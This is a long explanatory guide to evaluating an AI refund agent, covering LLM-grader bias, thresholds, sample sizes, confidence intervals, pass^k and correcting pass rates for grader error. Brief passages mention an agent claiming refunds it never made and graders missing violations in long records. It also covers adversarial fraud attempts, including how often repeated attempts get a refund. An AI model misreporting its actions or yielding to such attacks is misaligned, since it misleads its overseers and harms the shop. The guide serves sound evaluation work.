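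The shop's code already catches refunds that the agent only claims to have made. But the faithful-explanation grader has the full refund policy in its instructions, so it could credit the agent with stating a condition that appears only in the policy. The team can require the grader to quote the sentence in which the agent stated the condition, and have code check that the quotation appears in one of the agent's messages. The team can also run the grader with its full instructions on an unrelated reply, which should never pass.

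### Preferences between identical answers

A grader that must choose between two answers may find a difference where there is none. Usami and colleagues tested this by showing graders two copies of the same answer and allowing them to declare a tie. They tested four models under two sets of instructions, neutral and strict, on 102 tasks each. In seven of the eight combinations, the grader never preferred either copy. In the eighth, it did so twice. Zero preferences in 102 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

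One older model, Llama-3.1-8B, called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. The shop's software should therefore catch empty replies with code before they reach the grader. The team should also report the blank cases separately, because pooling the results would suggest that this grader picks a winner between equivalent answers two thirds of the time, when it never did so on ordinary text.

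Identical answers are an easy test of whether a grader can recognize a tie. In an earlier experiment with small models, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements on a checklist. Qwen2.5-14B had called a tie on every pair of identical text, but picked a winner in 99% of its verdicts on these pairs. In about half of the pairs, it chose whichever answer was in a particular position when shown the two answers in both orders. On a related test with computer code, three newer models called a tie on all 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but gave the same results on every permitted input.

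A strict grader can pass the duplicate test by calling ties too often. With neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better of two different answers in 168 of 204 verdicts, chose the worse one in 35 and called one tie. With strict instructions, it chose the worse one only 16 times but called 67 ties, so its correct verdicts fell to 120. The refund team should therefore compare the agent with itself, which should give ties, and with a copy that has a known fault, which should lose.

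### Format and wording

A grader's verdict should stay the same when someone adds a blank line to an explanation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for testing this. The tool makes altered copies of outputs with known labels. Some changes should not affect the verdict, such as different spacing, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content. Others should reverse it, such as a rewrite that breaks the rules. A person can review each altered copy before it goes to the graders.

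Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four models from 2024 and 2025. On HarmBench, a benchmark on harmful content, the graders gave the expected verdict on 72% of paraphrases but only 50% to 62% of copies with altered spacing. They conclude that changes in formatting generally affect graders more than changes in wording. They note an exception in FORTRESS, a benchmark on misuse, where the graders did worse on paraphrases (58%) than on copies with altered spacing (73% to 83%).

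These figures are rough because most tests used about ten examples, so one verdict could move a grader's score by ten points. They also mix the effect of the change with the grader's ordinary errors. On a set of student essays with scores from 1 to 6, the graders averaged only 38% on unaltered copies and 35% to 53% on copies with altered spacing, so spacing doesn't explain the graders' low scores. To isolate the effect, a team should compare the verdict on each altered copy with the verdict on the original, and rerun some originals to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

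The tool can also edit the full record of an agent's work. In 16 records with a new violation added, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and the other three models missed two each. Of 16 records edited to meet the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four and the other models wrongly failed one each. The best panel of three models was as accurate as the best single model. Sixteen records of each kind are too few to rank the models, but the results show that graders can miss a small fault in a long record.

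The refund team can reduce the effect of format by using code to standardise spacing and remove decorative formatting before grading. If the customer would see the difference, as with a policy summary written as one dense paragraph, the team should grade the row on clear explanations using the original response.

The format of the grader's own reply can also cause problems. Usami and colleagues required verdicts as plain structured data, but one model wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in extra formatting that the software couldn't accept. The researchers counted those replies as invalid and gave the model no result. Yang and colleagues had a worse problem in an experiment where two graders debated each verdict. When the software couldn't read a first reply, it recorded a vote for the first answer. Nobody logged how often this happened, so the size of the apparent improvement in accuracy, around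 30 percentage points for some pairings, is uncertain. The shop should store every raw reply and send unreadable ones to a person, never counting them as passes.

### Questions beyond the grader's competence

A grader can follow its instructions, ignore format and position, and usually agree with people's preferences, but still fail to identify the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84% of the MT-Bench pairs that had a winner, but it was right on only 66% of the JudgeBench items. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 96% of the same items, so some recent models are very good graders when there is a correct answer.

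Judging research ideas is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs whose labels they were strongly confident in. Estimated human agreement was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 reached 60%. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, newer models scored near or below chance.

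With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, so even the August result is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the difference between the two results doesn't show that newer models are worse. Together, the results suggest that models still aren't reliable judges of this kind of question, despite progress elsewhere.

This error shows up when experts agree with each other but the grader disagrees with them. If the experts also disagree with each other, the criterion needs work first. Most of the shop's questions are well within a current model's ability, because the grader only has to compare what the agent wrote with the policy it has been given. Whether consumer law overrides the policy for a faulty kettle is a harder question. The team could get a lawyer to write the answer once and include it in the grading instructions. If each case needs fresh legal judgement,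 a person should grade it.

### A new version of the grader

Suppose the shop tests two versions of its grader on the same 200 conversations. People have labelled 20 of the explanations bad and 180 good. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Bad explanations failed | Good explanations failed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 10 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 93% |
| New grader | 18 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 89% |

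The row's threshold is 92%, so the agent passes with the old grader and fails with the new one. The agent hasn't changed, and the new grader is better. Someone who saw only the two pass rates might spend a week looking for a fault in the agent's latest instructions.

When a score changes along with the grader, the change could reflect greater ability, a different bias, or a difference in how the software reads the replies. Yang and colleagues call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They tested two kinds of grader upgrade, larger Qwen3 models and newer MiniMax releases, on four sets of judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but on another set the largest Qwen3 model scored lower than the smallest (77% against 78%). None of the MiniMax updates made a statistically significant difference on any set. A newer or larger grader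 is therefore not always better, so the team has to measure the effect of each change on its own conversations.

A grader can also change without the team doing anything. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice. Most of the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had names that didn't specify a fixed version, so the same request could give a different verdict later.

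Yang and colleagues recommend keeping detailed records and comparing graders on the same items. The shop can build on that advice in three steps.

First, the team should pin the version by requesting a specific, dated release of the model wherever the provider offers one. It should list that version with each result, along with the rest of the grader's set-up. If the provider plans to withdraw the model, the team should start the next two steps while the old and new versions are both still available.

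Second, the team should keep a fixed sample of stored conversations and regrade it every month and before any planned change. It should compare verdicts conversation by conversation, because two graders with the same pass rate can fail different conversations. In the example, suppose the new grader fails everything the old one failed and eight more. If the two were equally strict, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all eight going the same way would be less than 1%, so the difference is unlikely to be random.

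Third, the shop should check the new grader against human labels, as it should after any other change to a grader, because the fixed sample can't show whether the changed verdicts are better. Here, the eight extra explanations that the new grader failed are all bad, so the shop should switch to it.

After switching graders, the team should regrade the stored conversations from the agent's previous version before comparing that version with the next one. The old score of 93% should stay in the records under the old grader's name, but it should not be charted with the new grader's scores. The operations director may also need to reconsider the 92% threshold, since the payments and support staff chose it when the grader was missing half of the bad explanations.

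## Setting thresholds and sample sizes

The shop's matrix sets thresholds of 97% for correct refunds and 92% for faithful explanations. Someone has to choose those numbers, and the team then needs enough trials to tell whether the agent meets them. We assume for now that every grader is always right.

### Where a threshold can come from

One way to set a threshold is to work backwards from the acceptable amount of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures. Suppose the refund agent will handle 2,000 requests a month, a wrong refund costs $20 on average to fix, and the shop can accept $1,200 a month in these costs. That budget covers 60 wrong refunds, or 3% of requests, so the threshold is 97%. With 20,000 requests a month and the same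 budget, the threshold would rise to 99.7%.

This method ties the number to a consequence that the operations director can judge, but it relies on rough estimates of cost and volume. It is also harder to apply when failures differ in severity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" per 1,000 requests for each use of a model, in which a critical failure counts three times as much as a medium one and six times as much as a minor one. For the shop, one refund to a thief is far worse than six clumsy replies, so it makes more sense to keep them in separate rows. The researchers at Princeton University point out that aircraft systems must similarly meet specific reliability targets for each category of consequence. They add that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that works alone.

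The shop could also base the threshold on how well its staff do now. If they settle 96% of requests correctly, an agent that meets a 97% threshold would be an improvement, but with a 99% threshold the shop might reject an agent that does better than its staff. The team would have to measure staff on the same tasks, with the same graders. Even with equal pass rates, staff and the agent can pose different risks. An employee who misreads the policy affects only her own customers, while the agent may make the same mistake with everyone until somebody notices.

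User expectations are a good basis for thresholds on waiting time and clarity, which customers can judge for themselves, but a poor one for thresholds on identity checks, because most customers will never know that the agent skipped one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a case study of a marketing-analytics assistant, bases its thresholds on several sources. The 80% threshold for task success came from the system's record in earlier trial use, and the 15-second limit on response time came from how long users would wait. The study also describes a 95% pass rate on safety tests as "near-zero tolerance", although that allows one test in 20 to fail.

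The last release's score is the easiest threshold to set. It requires no estimate of harm, and a drop below it suggests that something has broken, so it suits the regression row. But a first version has no earlier release to compare against, and a later version may inherit the faults of the one before it. If each release is allowed to score one percentage point lower than the one before, five releases can take the pass rate from 97% to 92% without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum pass rate prevents this.

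Each of these methods still involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) study the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level of accuracy". They find no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates and expect technical standards to leave the choice largely to the companies that build the systems. The shop should therefore record the reason for each threshold beside the number, so that someone can challenge it.

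### How much luck is in a score

Suppose a row has 100 independent tasks, one trial of each, and a threshold of 95%, so the agent can fail at most five tasks. The agent's true pass rate is the share it would pass if the team could test it on an endless supply of similar tasks, and its true failure rate, f, is the rest. The chance of at most five failures is the sum of C(100, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(100 − k) for k from 0 to 5, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 100.

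| True pass rate | Chance of passing the row with 100 tasks | Chance of passing the row with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |
| 92% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 6% | Under 1% |

If the passing threshold is 95% and the test has 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% fails 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% passes 18% of the time. With 500 tasks, the 92% agent almost never passes, but the 95% agent still has only a roughly even chance of passing. An agent therefore needs a true success rate above the threshold to pass reliably.

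This noise is also why the team must fix the threshold before it sees a score. If the team is willing to lower the threshold to 94% after a near miss, the 92% agent's chance of passing rises from 18% to 30%. If the team keeps the threshold at 95% but gives the unchanged agent up to five attempts to pass, each on 100 new tasks, the chance is 63%. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

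The team should settle more than the threshold in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a template for researchers, asks them to state the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule in advance, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. It also asks how they will treat malformed or refused responses, since leaving those out can change a result substantially. The shop should count a trial in which the agent crashes as a failure unless its plan says otherwise. As with the labels for tuning a grader, tasks that the team has used to improve the agent can't also be used to confirm the result. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, adopts this rule for its own study. The shop can keep the old tasks for regression tests, but it needs new ones for the release measurement.

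### Reaching 95% and being above 95%

If the agent passes 95 of 100 tasks, its score has reached 95%. That doesn't show that its true pass rate is very likely above 95%. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for pass rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 95 passes out of 100, the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

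A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works well for large test sets, and Miller (2024) recommends it for them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It can be badly wrong on small sets. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, for example, the interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for sets of up to a few hundred questions. They also found that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data, performed poorly, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against using it for small samples.

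To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's true pass rate is above 95%, the team needs a score that an agent at exactly 95% would reach no more than 5% of the time. Such an agent passes at least 98 of 100 tasks 12% of the time and at least 99 of them 4% of the time, so the team would need 99 passes. Even an agent with a true rate of 97% would reach that score only 19% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, 962 passes would be enough, and the 97% agent would reach that score about 94% of the time.

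*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression-testing agents, uses this stricter claim, so an agent passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the threshold. In one example with 50 trials and a threshold of 85%, the lower end is 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The shop should use the stricter claim for skipped identity checks, but it doesn't need that much certainty for every row. If an agent at 89% passes the clear-explanations row, where the threshold is 90%, the harm is small and easy to correct. The shop should write in the matrix which claim applies to each row, since "at least 95%" could mean either.

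### What a clean record supports

The identity row's 299 trials come from the zero-failure rule. If the true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − f)^n. A clean record is good evidence that the rate is below f when an agent failing at rate f would have at most a 5% chance of producing one:

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
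|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If n trials produce no failures, they support a failure rate below approximately 3/n, but never a rate of zero. Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that skips the identity check in only 0.1% of trials, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

The team could plan for 473 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same 1% limit. It has to choose between the two plans in advance. If it starts with 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only after a failure, an agent at the 1% limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. If an engineer fixes the agent after a failure, the team has to restart the count, because the earlier trials were run on a different system.

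If all 200 attacks in the adversarial row fail, that supports a success rate below about 1.5% for attacks like these. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents, warns that a record of zero successes is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in deployment comes from repeated ones. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. The shop could limit attempts per customer, and more testing alone can't replace that limit.

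### Trials that are not independent or representative

These calculations assume that trials are independent and that tasks are representative of the requests the agent will get. Variants of the same task are not independent. Suppose an engineer writes 30 customer stories and makes ten versions of each by changing names and products. If the versions of a story always pass or fail together, the team has 30 independent trials, not 300. Passing every trial then supports a failure rate below 9.5% instead of below 1%.

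Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula estimates how much the spread grows:

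√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.74, the formula gives an increase of 2.8 times, somewhat below the actual increase of about 3.5 times. Qiu attributes the gap to the formula's assumption of an unlimited supply of templates. Related tasks can be less similar than this. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

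Calculating uncertainty from groups of related tasks, instead of from single tasks, can remedy the problem after the fact. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, was three times as large as when calculated from single questions. Even this method underestimates the uncertainty when there are only a handful of groups, so writing more stories is better than writing more versions of each.

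The test environment can also make trials dependent on one another. Anthropic notes that trials are not independent if several fail because the server runs short of memory. The harness should record such faults so that the team can apply whatever rule it set for them.

A larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative tasks. Suppose the agent handles 99% of ordinary requests correctly but only 80% of those about sale items. If 5% of the test tasks concern sale items, it scores about 98%. In January, when sale items might account for 30% of real requests, its pass rate would be about 93%.

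### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A team that runs each task several times can summarise the results in two ways. If the agent passes a given task with probability p, and the trials are independent, then:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed = p^k

If a system succeeds on 95% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is over 99.9%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 77%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for five solutions, test them and keep one that works. It is misleading for refunds, because a correct payment on the second attempt doesn't undo a payment to the wrong person on the first. Pass^k is a better measure of consistency.

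Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that teams should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose two agents each pass 95% of trials on 100 tasks. The first has a 95% chance of passing on every task, so its pass^5 is 77%. The second always passes 95 tasks and always fails the other five, so its pass^5 is 95%, and the team knows which requests to send to staff.

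Estimating pass^k from a small number of trials also needs care. Suppose the agent passes four out of five trials of a task and the team wants pass^3. Cubing the 80% pass rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. An unbiased estimate uses the ten ways to choose three of the five trials. Only four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 40%. In general, with c successes in N trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(N, k).

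Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how much the measures can differ on work like the shop's. They ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, order changes and insurance claims:

| Model | Average pass rate | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | All 20 successful (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
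| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 was nine points ahead of Kimi-K3 on average but 30 points ahead on consistency. If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, could do most of the tasks sometimes but few of them every time.

Some teams make pass^k a release criterion. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, uses three to five trials per case. It requires every trial to succeed for safety rules. For ordinary rules, it gives 95% of cases as an example threshold but describes this figure as only "directional" when there are few scenarios. A 100% requirement has the same weakness when there are few trials. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 1% of trials has a 37% chance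 of passing every trial on 20 cases with five trials each.

### Accuracy on these tasks and on the wider population

The row for correct refunds has 1,000 trials but only 200 distinct tasks, because each task is run five times. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a single score can stand for: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

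The uncertainty differs between them. For benchmark accuracy, the only random variation comes from the system's answers, so running the same tasks again and again can make the estimate as precise as the team likes. For generalized accuracy, there is also the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. With M independently chosen tasks and N trials of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as:

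(variation between tasks + average variation within a task / N) / M

More trials per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 trials per task, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

Suppose the refund agent passes 972 of its 1,000 trials. If the 28 failures fall on 28 different tasks, the standard error for the wider population is about 0.5 points. If they all fall on six tasks, it is about 1.1 points. Either way, 97.2% is not convincing evidence that the true rate is above 97%. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running two trials per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and running four reduces it by half, but no number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds.

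NIST compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with each model's ability. These often gave narrower intervals but require extra assumptions about the data. Their difficulty estimates can also help to find faulty questions.

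The regression row should report benchmark accuracy, because the team wants to know whether the agent still does these 150 tasks. The director's decision depends on how the agent will perform for future customers, so the other rows should report generalized accuracy, though even that covers only requests similar to the test tasks.

### Comparing a version with the last release

Suppose the team runs the old and new versions of the agent once on the same 200 tasks. The new version fails 14 tasks that the old one passed and passes 8 that the old one failed. It therefore passes six fewer tasks overall, which lowers the pass rate by three percentage points.

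As in the comparison of two graders, only the 22 tasks whose results changed count. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would happen about 29% of the time (p ≈ 0.29), so this result is weak evidence of a decline. A split of 17 to 5 would have given a p of about 0.02.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so the data don't establish a decline, but they don't rule out an unacceptable one either. To show that a new version is not meaningfully worse, the team has to decide beforehand how large a drop it can accept, say two points, and then check that the whole interval lies above that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, called equivalence bounds.

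The team would need many more tasks to settle the matter. Miller gives a formula for the number required to detect a difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / δ²

If 22 of 200 tasks change result between versions, the variance of the difference is about 0.11, so detecting a three-point drop takes about 960 tasks. Using the same tasks for both versions helps keep this number down, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

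Some of the 22 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the old version twice would show how many task results change without any change to the agent. With several trials of each task, the team can compare pass rates task by task, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does to find tasks that have become more or less reliable. The average alone doesn't show how many tasks got worse. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training. Its average pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the tasks. Many of the individual changes were small enough to be noise, so the list of changed tasks is mainly useful for choosing which transcripts to read. If most of the refund agent's 14 new failures involve sale items, an engineer can start by checking how the agent handles them.

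### Many rows at once

Each extra row is another chance for a good agent to fail by bad luck. If ten independent rows each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing an acceptable agent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For the shop's eight rows, it would be about 34%. To keep the total for ten rows near 5%, each row's chance would have to be about 0.5%. In practice, the rows are related because one outdated policy document could cause failures in several of them, so the actual chance will differ.

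Statistical corrections can help when the team searches many comparisons for a decline. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, offers two. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't small enough. This limits the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags.

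The shop shouldn't use such a correction to excuse a failed hard gate, because demanding stronger evidence of a fault makes it easier for a dangerous agent to pass. Having many rows doesn't make the gates too lenient either. An agent that skips identity checks must pass the identity row to be released, so its chance of release is no higher than its chance of passing that row. The better way to protect good agents is to use more tasks and set the required score to keep both kinds of error low.

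A planned rerun on fresh tasks also reduces false failures, but it increases false passes. If a row wrongly fails a good agent 5% of the time and wrongly passes a bad one 5% of the time, allowing one rerun cuts false failures to 0.25% and nearly doubles false passes, to 9.75%. That may be acceptable for a row that tests whether the agent explains things clearly, but not for one that tests whether it gives refunds to strangers.

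## Correcting a pass rate for grader error

The thresholds so far assume the grader is always right. The language model that grades the faithful-explanation row makes mistakes, but once the team has measured its catch rate and false-alarm rate, they can calculate the true pass rate from the reported one.

### The correction formula

The earlier formula for comparing two versions of an agent, which adds the bad outputs that the grader catches to the good ones it wrongly fails, rearranges to:

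reported failure rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true failure rate = (reported failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The shop's weak grader has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, and its measured failure rate was 6%. The true failure rate is (0.06 − 0.022) / (0.40 − 0.022), or 10%. The true pass rate is therefore 90% rather than the reported 94%, and falls below the 92% threshold. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

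Grader errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose a better grader has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. An agent that fails 7% of the time gets a reported failure rate of 8.2%, because the false alarms on its many good explanations outnumber the missed failures. The agent would fail the row although its true pass rate is 93%.

The correction also magnifies errors in the reported rate. Because the weak grader's two rates are only 38 percentage points apart, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 2.6 points in the corrected one. The grader's two rates are also estimates. The team based the 2.2% false-alarm rate on four false alarms among 180 good explanations. If it had seen eight, the same reported 6% would give a true failure rate of 4.4% instead of 10%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for both sources of error. With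 2,000 graded explanations and the shop's 200 labels, the interval for the true pass rate runs from about 83% to about 98%, which is too wide to show whether the agent meets a 92% threshold.

### A test that allows for uncertain rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the relation into a pass-or-fail test. It starts from the assumption that the agent is too unreliable, and certifies it only if the evidence against that is strong enough:

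1. Choose the highest failure rate the row can tolerate and the acceptable risk of certifying an agent that exceeds it. For the shop these are 8% and 5%.
2. Have people label a small set of outputs, run the grader on the same set, and estimate its catch rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Run the grader on a much larger set that nobody has labelled.
4. Convert the tolerated failure rate into the rate that this grader would report for it.
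5. Subtract a margin for uncertainty.
6. Certify the agent only if the grader's reported failure rate is below the result.

If a is the tolerated failure rate, C the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, the converted threshold is t = F + (C − F) × a. The margin for 95% confidence is:

1.645 × √(t(1 − t)/n + a² × C(1 − C)/b + (1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/g)

Here n is the number of outputs that only the grader has scored, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people have labelled. The first term under the root is the sampling noise in the large set. The other two are the uncertainty in the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. With 2,000 graded outputs, the shop's two graders give these rounded figures:

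| | Weak grader | Better grader |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | 40% and 2.2% | 90% and 2% |
| Human labels | 20 bad, 180 good | 100 bad, 300 good |
| Converted threshold | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| Margin | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported failures must be below | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| True failure rate at that limit | 1.8% | 6.1% |

If the standard tolerates an 8% failure rate, an agent scored by the weak grader has only an even chance of passing when its true failure rate is about 1.8%. With the better grader, a true failure rate of 6.1% gives an even chance, and the agent needs a rate of about 5.2% to pass four times out of five.

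The table also helps the team decide what to pay for. Grading an unlimited number of outputs with the weak grader would raise its limit only from 2.9% to 3.0%, because nearly all of the margin comes from having few labels. With the better grader, the largest source of uncertainty is the false-alarm rate, since most explanations are good and a small error in that rate affects all of the good ones. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing labels between bad and good outputs after a pilot with about ten of each. For the better grader, the rule would assign roughly 70 of 400 labels to bad outputs and 330 to good ones.

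The guarantee is that an agent failing 8% of the time or more will pass in no more than about 5% of tests. The 5% is approximate because, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding for finite samples, their theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of labels and graded outputs grow. The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the team has counted only a few errors. If the grader caught all 20 labelled failures, the formula would set the catch rate at exactly 100%, with no margin for error, even though a true rate of 86% would be consistent with that result. Overestimating the catch rate raises the limit and lets worse agents pass. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact binomial bounds (Clopper-Pearson intervals) in such cases.

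The 5% risk also includes chance variation in the labelled set. If the shop draws a misleading set and reuses it for ten releases, the same error will affect all ten tests.

### Using the human labels directly

The team could instead ignore the grader, have people label a random sample, and count the failures. By the same approximation, 200 labels would be enough to certify an agent with a failure rate below 4.8%. Corrected results from the weak grader would certify the agent only if its failure rate were below 1.8%, so using them is worse than ignoring the grader.

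Even the better grader helps only a little. A random sample of 400 human labels gives a limit of 5.8%, compared with 6.1% with the grader's help. Matching the grader-assisted test would take about 560 human labels, so the 2,000 automatic verdicts save about 160 human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected score. But GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone on AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark.

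Using only human labels is best when the grader is weak or the team can label enough outputs to settle the question. It also requires no assumptions about the grader's error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

A third method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes no assumptions about how the grader reaches its verdicts. It starts with the grader's failure rate on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the grader on the labelled set:

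estimated failure rate = grader's rate on the large set + (people's rate − grader's rate on the labelled set)

Suppose people fail 10% of 200 random explanations, the weak grader fails 6% of the same ones, and the grader fails 7% of the large set. The estimate adds the 4-point gap between people and the grader to the 7%, which gives 11%. The correction formula would give 12.6%, because it magnifies the 1-point difference between the grader's failure rates on the large set and the sample.

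*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the grader's results on the large set move the estimate from the human-only one. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The software estimates the best weight from the data. Here it is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 10.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples, the original prediction-powered method is more precise than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as either. Applying their formulas to the shop's graders, with randomly chosen labels and 2,000 graded outputs, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

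| Method | Weak grader, 200 labels, true failure rate 10% | Better grader, 400 labels, true failure rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Correction formula | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Chen and colleagues found a larger gap on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where they had only 40 to 50 labels per comparison and the graders were poor. The correction formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Feng and colleagues also found that tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more good systems than their own test did. They argue that their test is still useful because it shows the grader's two error rates, which helps a team decide whether to improve the grader or replace it.

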